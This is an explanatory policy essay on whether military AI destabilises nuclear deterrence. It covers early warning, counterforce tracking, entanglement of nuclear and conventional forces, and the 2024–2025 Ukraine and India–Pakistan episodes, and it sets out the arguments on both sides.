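# Does Military AI Destabilise Nuclear Deterrence? The Case For and the Counter-Arguments from History

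## What makes nuclear deterrence stable, and where does military AI touch it?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 warheads deployed and China has about 620 in total, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Historians disagree about how much deterrence contributed to this, but strategists broadly agree that deterrence would fail if a state came to believe that it gains by shooting first or loses too much by waiting.

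Military AI might affect deterrence by changing those beliefs. Armed forces now use it to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer drones, and analysts have argued for most of a decade over whether this makes nuclear war more likely.

### Deterrence by retaliation

A threat to retaliate is credible only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's attack. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack is called second-strike capability. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability directly because they target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A state with perfect counterforce capability could disarm its rival and then dictate terms, so states want this capability and fear rivals having it.

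States protect their second-strike forces largely by hiding them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) recount how more accurate warheads made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable. The United States, Russia and China turned to submarines and mobile launchers as the forces most likely to survive.

Missiles that survive an attack still need orders to launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which a state receives warning of an attack, decides what to do and directs its nuclear forces. An attacker that could not find the missiles might still cut communications between them and the leader. States can guard against this, but each method carries its own danger. Under launch on warning, a state may fire its missiles after detecting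 an attack and before it lands. This saves the missiles but depends on the sensors being right, and it leaves the leader only the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment at which an order can still take effect, which the literature calls decision time. Under pre-delegation, a national leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, so that killing the leader does not prevent retaliation. This also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

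During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's society even after suffering an all-out attack. Geist and Lohn describe this mutual assured destruction as a condition both sides hoped to escape, and alliances were part of the reason. An attack on an ally is harder to deter than an attack on one's own territory, because the ally may doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for European ones. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. The arsenal the United States built partly to reassure its allies looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for a first strike.

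### Pressure to race, to strike first and to escalate

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, escalate or engage in an arms race. These pressures arise at different times.

In peacetime, the pressure is to build more weapons. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington see a sprint towards parity, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, contrasts this view with Chinese sources, which suggest that the force has been shaped since the 1960s by whom China's leaders judge to be the main adversary. On that second view, AI would matter only as one of the things that make the United States look threatening to them.

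Once conventional fighting has begun, a state may come under pressure to escalate because it is losing, or because its radars have gone dark and its leaders wonder whether a nuclear attack comes next. Escalation can be intentional or inadvertent. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as when it bombs an air-defence radar that also gives warning of nuclear attack.

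Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to strike first when war seems near. A small model shows where that pressure comes from.

Take two states, A and B, with 100 missiles each. Count only the damage that a state suffers, and set it at 100 if the enemy fires its full force first. If B strikes first, it destroys some of A's missiles and A retaliates with the rest. Let *a* be the share of A's missiles that survives, so that B suffers 100*a*. If B waits, it suffers 100 if A attacks and nothing if A does not. B puts the probability of an attack by A at *p*. Waiting therefore costs B 100*p* on average, and B does better by striking whenever

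*p* > *a*

If 90 per cent of A's missiles would survive a first strike, B has to be more than 90 per cent sure that A will attack before shooting first makes sense. If only 20 per cent would survive, being 25 per cent sure is enough. The same calculation applies to A, whose threshold is *b*, the share of B's missiles that would survive a strike by A.

B's fear for its own weapons matters because, when *b* is low, B knows that A needs little suspicion to attack, so B's estimate of *p* rises. A can follow that reasoning, so its own estimate rises too. Both states would prefer that nobody fire, but each may still fire because it expects the other to. Thomas Schelling, the best-known American strategic theorist of the Cold War, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

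The model leaves out a lot. Twenty surviving missiles could still kill millions of people, and a leader who finds that intolerable will not strike first at almost any value of *p*. The model also treats the two sides as identical. Suppose instead that A is much stronger, so that 90 per cent of its missiles would survive a strike by B but only 20 per cent of B's would survive a strike by A. B would gain almost nothing by attacking first but could lose most of its force by waiting. It would probably build more missiles, hide them better, or adopt launch on warning. China seems to fit this case better than the symmetrical one. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, sees Chinese doctrine shifting towards that posture, and finds more evidence of the shift in the sensors and the command chain than in the warhead count. For a state in this position, the main danger is a false alarm rather than a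 planned first strike.

Relieving one pressure can also add to another. Geist and Lohn treat a surprise attack and a crisis as separate problems because their remedies conflict. The threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to a surprise attack. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving nuclear forces to send signals, the same automatic response can turn a misreading into a war.

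### Where AI meets nuclear forces

Military AI here means software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising a missile launcher in a satellite image or proposing a target. Most of it now rests on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It touches nuclear forces at five main points:

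- Early warning depends on satellites and radars that detect missile launches. In the American system, semi-automated technology detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret the result, as Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains. Machine learning could help to weed out false alarms. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a launch's infrared signature with known ones, or spot a faulty sensor.
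- Intelligence and tracking software could help to find the mobile launchers and submarines on which a second strike depends. The ambition is old. In the late 1980s an American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.
- Decision support covers software that summarises a situation, predicts what an enemy will do or suggests options. It needs no connection to a launcher to influence a launch.
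- Autonomous vehicles can carry sensors or weapons. The extreme case is Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered undersea drone with a thermonuclear warhead, which Russian television revealed in 2015. Radio contact under water is difficult, so the drone has to steer itself past defences.
- Conventional strike is the use of non-nuclear weapons, with AI helping to choose and reach the targets. If such weapons could destroy missiles or command posts, a state could threaten a disarming attack without threatening nuclear war, and the threat would be easier to believe.

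Some of these uses are part of nuclear systems, such as early-warning software, a decision aid for a president, or a nuclear-armed drone. Others, such as software that picks targets for an ordinary air campaign, are not. Pledges that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons cover only the first group. But AI in conventional systems can also affect nuclear forces, by helping to find them or by causing unintentional strikes on them. Such strikes become possible where nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or command networks, which the literature calls commingling or entanglement. The strategic-studies scholar James Johnson has built an argument on this overlap.

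Cyber operations blur the boundary further. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Experts in a US–China dialogue described this scenario in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### How far integration had gone by late 2026

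In the United States, AI has gone much further into conventional operations than into nuclear ones. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described AI in nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Some work continued, including on cybersecurity for NC3, but the department focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. American forces had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, and Agahi adds that it significantly reduced targeting time. The same month, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described the next step in that direction.

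Most publicly known uses of AI in nuclear forces are modest. One is missile maintenance, which is far removed from launch decisions. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to the maintenance data for its ageing Minuteman III missiles. That data is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems.

Early warning is closer to nuclear deterrence. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents this as an attempt to reduce the confusion of missile defence. DIU's specification, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires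 the software to display data within five seconds of receiving it, and ideally within two, and to show its reasoning and confidence scores. Alerts must suit an analyst who takes part in each decision, a human who only supervises, or an automated workflow. The software would not make nuclear decisions, but the satellites and radars that serve missile defence can also serve nuclear warning, so software bought for missile defence may change the nuclear warning a president sees.

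The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published days before Scharre and Depp's assessment, is more pessimistic. It uses contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used in the Iran campaign is on its way into the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations. These aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike, and AI would help to predict the launch. The two accounts can be partly reconciled because Scharre and Depp describe priorities in mid-2026, while the article describes a longer-term trend. If left-of-launch planning does grow, it should be classed as counterforce, and a rival would probably react to it as described in the model above.

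Russia shows a similar imbalance. Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said in November 2026 that the armed forces were introducing AI for battlefield decisions and testing part of it in combat, according to RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026). Khomyakov (2026), in *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption*, reports that all six groupings of Russian forces have used services from SVOD, a digital system that gives commanders and soldiers information for their decisions. Ukrainian investigators say that no human picked the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026).

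On the nuclear side, the best-known Russian system is older than modern AI. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. They reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would launch the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leadership. They seem to have settled on Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field but still require a human to act. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI, but those accounts are thin evidence for how it works today.

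The best recent evidence on China concerns its fear of American AI as much as its own use of AI. Stanciuc reports that a *New York Times* correspondent reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that AI would help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. No American source cited here confirms their projection, but it matters because China plans against what it thinks the United States can do. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. It test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026 and is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. The Chinese military's newspaper has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's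 Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise will hold.

### The dispute

Most of the positions in today's debate had already appeared by 2017, when RAND held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 nuclear-security and AI experts, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI, because data would stay scarce and decoys would work. "Alarmists" thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or that a rival's belief in such a capability would be destabilising by itself. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an adversary can fool machine learning, which could support either conclusion. A state confident that it can hide its launchers from an enemy's AI has less to fear, but one confident that it can trick an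 enemy's warning system might be tempted to attack.

Geist and Lohn's main example, the hunt for mobile launchers, partly supports both the Complacents and the Alarmists. A launcher can move while the weapon is in flight, so even perfect knowledge of its position does not guarantee a hit. In RAND's model, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, from a submarine missile with a ten-minute flight time. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would cut that to one or two, and conventional munitions might be enough if fired from a few minutes away. An attacker would therefore have to base its weapons close to the launchers, and would still have only minutes to act. The launchers' owner, seeing those weapons arrive on its periphery, might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

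They also considered an AI adviser with no link to any weapon. They expected that once software beat people at military wargames, commanders would rate its advice as highly as a human adviser's. Yet it could not have learned from a real nuclear exchange, because there has never been one.

Those who think military AI destabilises deterrence argue that it adds to all three pressures at once. Better tracking makes a second strike look less certain, so the threatened state builds more missiles, adopts launch on warning or delegates launch authority in advance. Faster conventional war leaves less time to notice a mistake. *The Economist* has warned that a clash between two armies using AI could escalate before people can judge the consequences, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026). Software is also hard to inspect. Boulanin (2019), in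 the essay collection *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, points out that this makes a rival's real capability difficult to assess, so a state might change its doctrine based on belief alone. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, is collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

Sceptics doubt both that military AI will work as well as predicted and that it would lead to war. Participants in RAND's first workshop suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. AI might also remove some old dangers by catching errors like the 1983 malfunction that led Soviet early-warning systems to report an American attack that did not exist. Boulanin's contributors mostly see AI as aggravating familiar risks, for which remedies such as lower alert levels already exist. The introduction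 to the 2026 roundtable concedes that the cyber, space and precision weapons used around Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. Sceptics add that forecasts of military revolution have often failed, and that the effects of earlier weapons depended on politics, doctrine and the forces a state already had. However, pursuing military AI could be destabilising even if the technology falls short. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence, the pursuit of which upset arms-race stability even though the technology was not viable.

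## How could AI in a conventional war put nuclear forces at risk by accident?

Nuclear and conventional forces share so much equipment that an attack on one can damage the other. For instance, the American satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missile launches against targets in Europe. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton imagines Russia attacking those satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past European missile defences. This would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

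Strategists have worried about this kind of mistake since the early 1980s, long before anyone connected it with AI. So it matters how much AI adds to the danger, and whether leaders would use nuclear weapons if their nuclear forces came under conventional attack.

### From submarines to satellites

The political scientist Barry Posen first made the argument about NATO's northern flank in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), where he warned that the pressures of a large conventional war could drive leaders into decisions they did not intend or want to make. In the 1980s, the US Navy planned to send attack submarines into Soviet waters to sink submarines carrying nuclear missiles, even though NATO's policy was to keep any war conventional for as long as possible. Posen told Filipoff, in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that these attacks would have turned the conventional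 phase of the war into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack". Moscow might have used nuclear weapons to warn the Americans off.

The plan's supporters argued that it would tie down Soviet attack submarines, which might otherwise sink convoys in the Atlantic, and that the threat would help deter war. Posen thought the existence of American attack submarines would be enough to keep the Soviet ones at home. He also feared that the plan might start an unnecessary war. Missile submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, so the Navy would have wanted to rush its own submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, and that might have set off the fighting. Neither side's claims were ever tested, which Posen called fortunate.

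*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare. Posen argued that ordinary operations can lead to nuclear escalation even without an accident or a leader who prefers nuclear war. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) identifies three causes in Posen's work: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less safe; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour the offensive.

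In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied the argument to command systems rather than submarines. He pointed out that conventional weapons could increasingly reach satellites, radars and transmitters in space or far from any likely battlefield. Many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

### How an ordinary attack becomes a nuclear crisis

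The argument starts with equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment calls this entanglement, a term it also uses for conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples of shared equipment from all three great powers. American early-warning satellites and radars also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades. Sharing has become riskier partly because savings after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups (Acton, 2019, *For Better or for Worse*).

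In a war, each side would have conventional reasons to attack this equipment. The United States might destroy a Russian early-warning radar because the radar could help Russia shoot down American satellites. Acton calls this an "incidental attack", one aimed at the enemy's conventional operations that also degrades its nuclear command. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, observes that almost every major American campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, a strike on leaders could remove the people who control the nuclear weapons, whether or not the United States intended it.

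Conventional operations can also threaten nuclear forces without involving any shared system. An adversary may be unable to tell whether American forces are hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines. A pilot may mistake a nuclear missile for a conventional one that looks the same and bomb it. Acton and his co-authors add that a state may mistake code planted only to gather intelligence for a cyber weapon.

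The victim then has to decide what the attack means before the enemy's plan is clear. Press explains that even limited damage would be alarming because an attacker planning a disarming strike does not need to destroy the whole command network. It can use a few weapons to delay warning, decisions or orders, giving other weapons time to destroy the missiles. The network also has far fewer targets than the forces it controls. Even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its delivery systems. To a state that loses two or three such sites, the attack therefore looks like the opening of a disarming strike.

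The Pentagon accepted part of this reasoning in its 2019 report on China's military, writing that an adversary's attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could inadvertently degrade nuclear command and create pressure to use nuclear weapons or lose them. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* points out that the unnamed "adversary" is the United States, and that the observation led to no guidance for American war planning.

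How the victim would respond depends on which state it is. Acton and colleagues expect that Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its missiles so that it could fire quickly if its radars then detected an attack or stopped working. In extreme circumstances, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust that promise. But if China moved its mobile missiles out of their bases for safety, American intelligence could mistake this for preparation to launch them.

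The United States could be the victim too, but its fears would be different because neither China nor Russia could disarm it. Acton identifies two risks. In "misinterpreted warning", Washington wrongly concludes from an attack on its sensors that a nuclear strike is coming. The "damage-limitation window" arises from American plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible if a war turns nuclear. This would require very good sensors, for example to find mobile missiles. If the enemy was attacking those sensors, American leaders might feel that they had to act now or give up the option. In a preface added later, Acton stresses that he thinks the operation would almost certainly fail anyway, but he worries that leaders might not know this or might not want to give it up.

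Chinese and Russian experts generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Acton and his co-authors think this makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the danger do little about it in peacetime and may assume the worst about ambiguous events once a war begins.

### Johnson's drones and gliders

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this argument to conventional weapons improved by AI. His two main examples are drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate their movements, and hypersonic weapons, which fly at several times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. He does not assume that armed forces will be able to field all of these weapons soon.

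Hundreds of cheap drones together might overwhelm even heavily defended regions such as China's coast, although a single one is no threat to an advanced fighter aircraft. Johnson says a swarm could find and track mobile missile launchers and their command posts, help missiles reach their targets, and hunt submarines. It could also jam or destroy air defences and early-warning systems, which would clear the way for a larger attack. He acknowledges that swarms could also protect a state by absorbing incoming missiles or luring them off course.

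The swarm could cause alarm even without a nuclear target. If the United States programmed underwater drones to threaten only China's attack submarines, Chinese commanders might still fear for their missile submarines, which are few compared with those of the United States and Russia. Experts disagree about whether drones could reliably find a submerged missile submarine (see "Can AI find the missiles and submarines that must survive a first strike?"). Johnson thinks the fear would do harm even if they could not. He admits, though, that testing this scenario would require a better understanding of how China thinks about its own forces.

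The hypersonic example concerns boost-glide weapons, which a rocket carries up to high speed before they glide towards the target. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable arc, so a defender can work out roughly where it will land. A glider can turn. Imagine that China's early-warning system detects one leaving the United States. A commander in Beijing would face three uncertainties:

- The glider might not be heading for China at all. Johnson calls this destination ambiguity.
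- If it is heading for China, the commander does not know what it will hit. A conventional air base and a nuclear command post may lie in the same region, or at the same site. This is target ambiguity.
- Even with the target known, the commander cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional, which is warhead ambiguity.

Johnson expects a commander in this position to assume the worst. Better early warning, including warning improved by AI, could give Beijing more confidence that its forces would survive. But the commander would also see an ambiguous weapon earlier in a conflict, which could lead to a decision to fire under a launch-on-warning posture.

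In this scenario, AI mainly makes the gliders more useful. No human can steer one at such speeds. Software could plan the flight within minutes for a person to approve, then correct the glider's course on the way and follow a mobile launcher that moves after the glider has left. That could make a conventional attack on mobile missiles practical. However, the three ambiguities come from the glider's ability to turn and carry different warheads, so a commander would face them even if the glider used no machine learning.

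Johnson concedes that faster war, shorter decision time and the commingling of nuclear and conventional forces all grew out of the wider computer revolution and "would have likely occurred whether AI were involved or not". He calls AI a "force multiplier" for these trends rather than their cause, which is a more modest claim than the article's subtitle, *A Threat to Strategic Stability*, suggests. If he is right, banning military AI would leave most of the commingling problem in place, and separating nuclear from conventional forces would reduce the danger with or without AI.

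Johnson argues, more boldly, that AI's effect on stability will depend at least as much on what states believe it can do as on what it actually does. A swarm that could never carry out a disarming strike would still be destabilising if the other side thought it could. There is some evidence of such misperception. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and development.

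But a threat that works only through belief is hard to test, because almost any evidence about what the weapons can do is compatible with it. The same argument applies to every feared technology, so it does not show that AI is worse than missile defence or cyber weapons. Beliefs can also become less fearful, as they might if Chinese planners saw AI-guided weapons fail against decoys.

### What AI adds at each stage

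AI has so far done little to make nuclear and conventional forces share systems. Armed forces sent both kinds of signals through the same satellites because it was cheaper, and China and Russia have their own reasons for keeping nuclear and conventional forces together. New software could increase this overlap. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, for example, wants a program that merges every sensor into one picture. Such a program would make each sensor useful for more purposes and so give an enemy more reasons to attack it.

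AI would probably add most to the risk by increasing the number and reach of conventional attacks. Software that sorts intelligence faster can propose more targets in a day, and some of them will be radars or command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Self-steering drones can go deep into enemy territory without risking a crew. Acton and colleagues made a similar point about underwater vehicles in 2018, arguing that commanders could use uncrewed vessels more aggressively than crewed ones.

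It is less clear whether AI would cause more mistaken attacks. Better image recognition might distinguish two missile types that a tired analyst would confuse. But the DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and image recognition would not help if the missile looks the same with both. Targeting software could also include a list of sites it must never propose. This safeguard would be fairly easy to add if commanders were willing to give up those targets.

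AI could help or hinder the victim in interpreting the attack. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that it might reduce misperception by helping leaders distinguish real signals from noise, but warns that such software may be unable to explain its conclusions. Johnson is more worried about deliberate deception. When leaders are already struggling with too much information, for instance, someone could use AI to spread false reports that missiles have left their garrisons. During the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, false and doctored images spread on social media and fed calls for retaliation.

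A human leader still decides how to respond. AI may leave that leader less time (see "Does AI leave leaders less time to decide, or more?"), but it does not give them a reason to fire.

### Would a leader under attack use nuclear weapons?

The main sceptical reply is that a state usually has no good reason to fire its nuclear weapons first. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that the opposing theory rests entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state will fire its nuclear weapons rather than let an enemy destroy them. They call this a false dilemma, because a leader who fears a disarming strike can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move missiles into tunnels. Firing first is the worst option if the enemy can retaliate, since it invites the attack the leader fears.

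The model of two states with 100 missiles each gives the same result. So much of the American force would survive a first strike that China would gain from attacking first only if it were nearly certain that an American nuclear attack was coming. A damaged radar would not make it that certain.

Kroenig and Massa add a practical objection to the fear of ambiguous weapons, which is that the victim would have little time to react. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and first detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in about six minutes. In that time the victim would have to confirm what it is, reach the national leader, decide, send orders and launch. Kroenig and Massa doubt any state could do this without automatic launch or pre-delegation, and say no nuclear-armed state has such a plan for this purpose. Many American aircraft are also stealthy, so the victim might see nothing until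 the bombs fell.

They even think commingling nuclear and conventional forces can help, because it gives an attacker more targets to destroy and so makes a disarming strike harder. An enemy may also hold back from bombing conventional missiles that sit beside nuclear ones. Acton and his co-authors agree that China may resist separating its forces partly because the mixture deters American attacks. But the mixture deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the conflict could escalate, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that an attacker using conventional weapons would instead count on the victim hesitating to respond with nuclear ones.

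This reply is strong against the claim that a vulnerable state would launch an all-out first strike, but weaker on the less drastic steps that Posen and Acton also describe, such as raising alert levels, dispersing weapons or delegating authority to launch. Kroenig and Massa accept that these steps could make an accident more likely and say the possibility may deserve further study. Part of their case is also out of date. In 2021 they pointed out that China had no robust early-warning system and that the evidence for a shift to launch on warning was unclear, but by 2026 analysts saw that shift in China's sensors and chain of command.

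Kroenig and Massa's historical cases mostly involve dual-capable weapons. American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional raids in the Korean War, and Soviet fighters fought them. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces at Kargil in 1999, and used them against Pakistan again in 2019. Nobody mistook these flights for a nuclear attack and responded with nuclear weapons. Their closest case of an attack on command systems is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command network and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa call the case an imperfect analogue. They also acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war against each other that could test the theory.

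### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

Since then, Ukraine has directly attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. On 23 May 2024 its drones hit the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, part of the network that would detect incoming ballistic missiles. Satellite images showed damage to one of the radar buildings. Three days later a drone attacked another early-warning radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan, though the damage there was less clear.

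The United States and Ukraine disagreed about what the radars were for. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned, because they did not think the sites had supported Russia's war in Ukraine and feared that Moscow would see a threat to its nuclear deterrent. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. Russian officers had little reason to be sure whether the radars were a conventional target when even these two allies could not agree.

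The strikes looked still more dangerous because Russia's published nuclear doctrine had, since 2020, said that attacks on critical sites could justify nuclear use if the damage would disrupt a nuclear response. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons or announce any change in their alert status in response. It did revise the doctrine that November, and the new text mentions a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border. That revision is hard to attribute to the radar strikes, because the argument at the time was mainly about whether Western governments would let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia.

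The attack on the bombers was much larger. On 1 June 2025, in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, 117 small drones flew out of trucks that agents had parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The drones struck aircraft including Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles but had spent the war firing conventional ones at Ukraine. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

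AI played a supporting role in the operation. According to the security service, human operators flew the drones remotely, and when some drones lost their signal, software took over and kept them on a planned route. This matters for the commingling argument because jamming is one of the main defences of a remote air base. But the operation depended at least as much on smuggling and access to Russia's mobile-phone network. There is no good public evidence that AI guided the drones in the radar strikes a year earlier.

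Russia responded to the loss of its bombers with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, and moved some surviving bombers to more distant bases. Dispersal was one of the responses Acton and his co-authors had predicted, and in this case it led to nothing worse. American officials knew why the aircraft were moving and had no reason to expect a nuclear strike.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

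The conflict between India and Pakistan is a harder test in one respect, because both sides had nuclear weapons. It began after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, Indian forces struck what they described as terrorist sites, and four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed.

On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Another was near Sargodha, not far from the Kirana Hills, where many analysts think Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had bombed the hills themselves. A senior Indian air force officer denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

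The role of AI is disputed, and some accounts go beyond their evidence. The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure, and states without evidence that India made such an attack in 2025. Strikes on an air base beside a nuclear headquarters do fit a broad definition of "nuclear-related", but they do not show that AI chose the targets, and the cruise missiles that India used against the bases do not need AI to hit a runway. There is better evidence for a more limited use of autonomy. Pakistan said that it had shot down Israeli-made Harop drones, loitering munitions that circle over an area and can home in on radar signals by themselves. India said that it had knocked out an air-defence system at Lahore.

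Pakistan faced an unusually clear case of warhead ambiguity. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said afterwards that when an Indian BrahMos cruise missile came towards Nur Khan, the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether it carried a nuclear warhead. He may have had political reasons to stress the danger. Still, his account closely matches Johnson's scenario, except that Pakistan did not assume the worst, or at least did not act on that assumption. Pakistan struck back with conventional weapons. It also announced that the body in charge of its nuclear weapons would meet, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. Many observers took the announcement as a signal to Washington to intervene, and a ceasefire followed the same day.

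### What the absence of nuclear use shows

These episodes count against the strongest version of the theory, in which conventional damage to nuclear-related forces quickly creates irresistible pressure to fire. Leaders in Moscow and Pakistan had time to respond in other ways, as Kroenig and Massa would have predicted. But the episodes are consistent with the weaker version, in which each such attack adds a modest risk. If each of the three episodes had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all three without it would have been 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk each time, it would still have been about 51 per cent. Three episodes are too few to distinguish reliably between these levels of risk.

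The cases were also less likely to escalate than the war that Acton and Johnson have in mind. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have taken the loss of a radar as the start of a nuclear strike only if it believed that the United States was about to attack, and American officials were openly complaining about the strikes. Russia still had other radars, and most of its deployed warheads were on land-based missiles and submarines that the drones did not hit. India's attacks on the air bases were brief and left Pakistan's missile force largely intact. A long war between the United States and China, in which a state that could plausibly launch a disarming strike repeatedly attacked the other's satellites and command posts, would combine conditions that have never occurred together. Talmadge's Cold War cases bear on what those conditions are (see "When new weapons changed the risk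 of escalation, what did it depend on?").

Sceptics can also reply that war plans already allow for conventional defeat. During much of the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia have comparable plans today against enemies with stronger conventional forces. If AI helps one side win faster, the loser sooner reaches a point for which it has prepared. Any nuclear use would then be a deliberate choice to stop a defeat and would have little to do with misreading a radar strike. Kroenig and Massa accept that Kim Jong Un might use nuclear weapons if he faced a full invasion and had nothing left to lose, but they distinguish this from inadvertent escalation.

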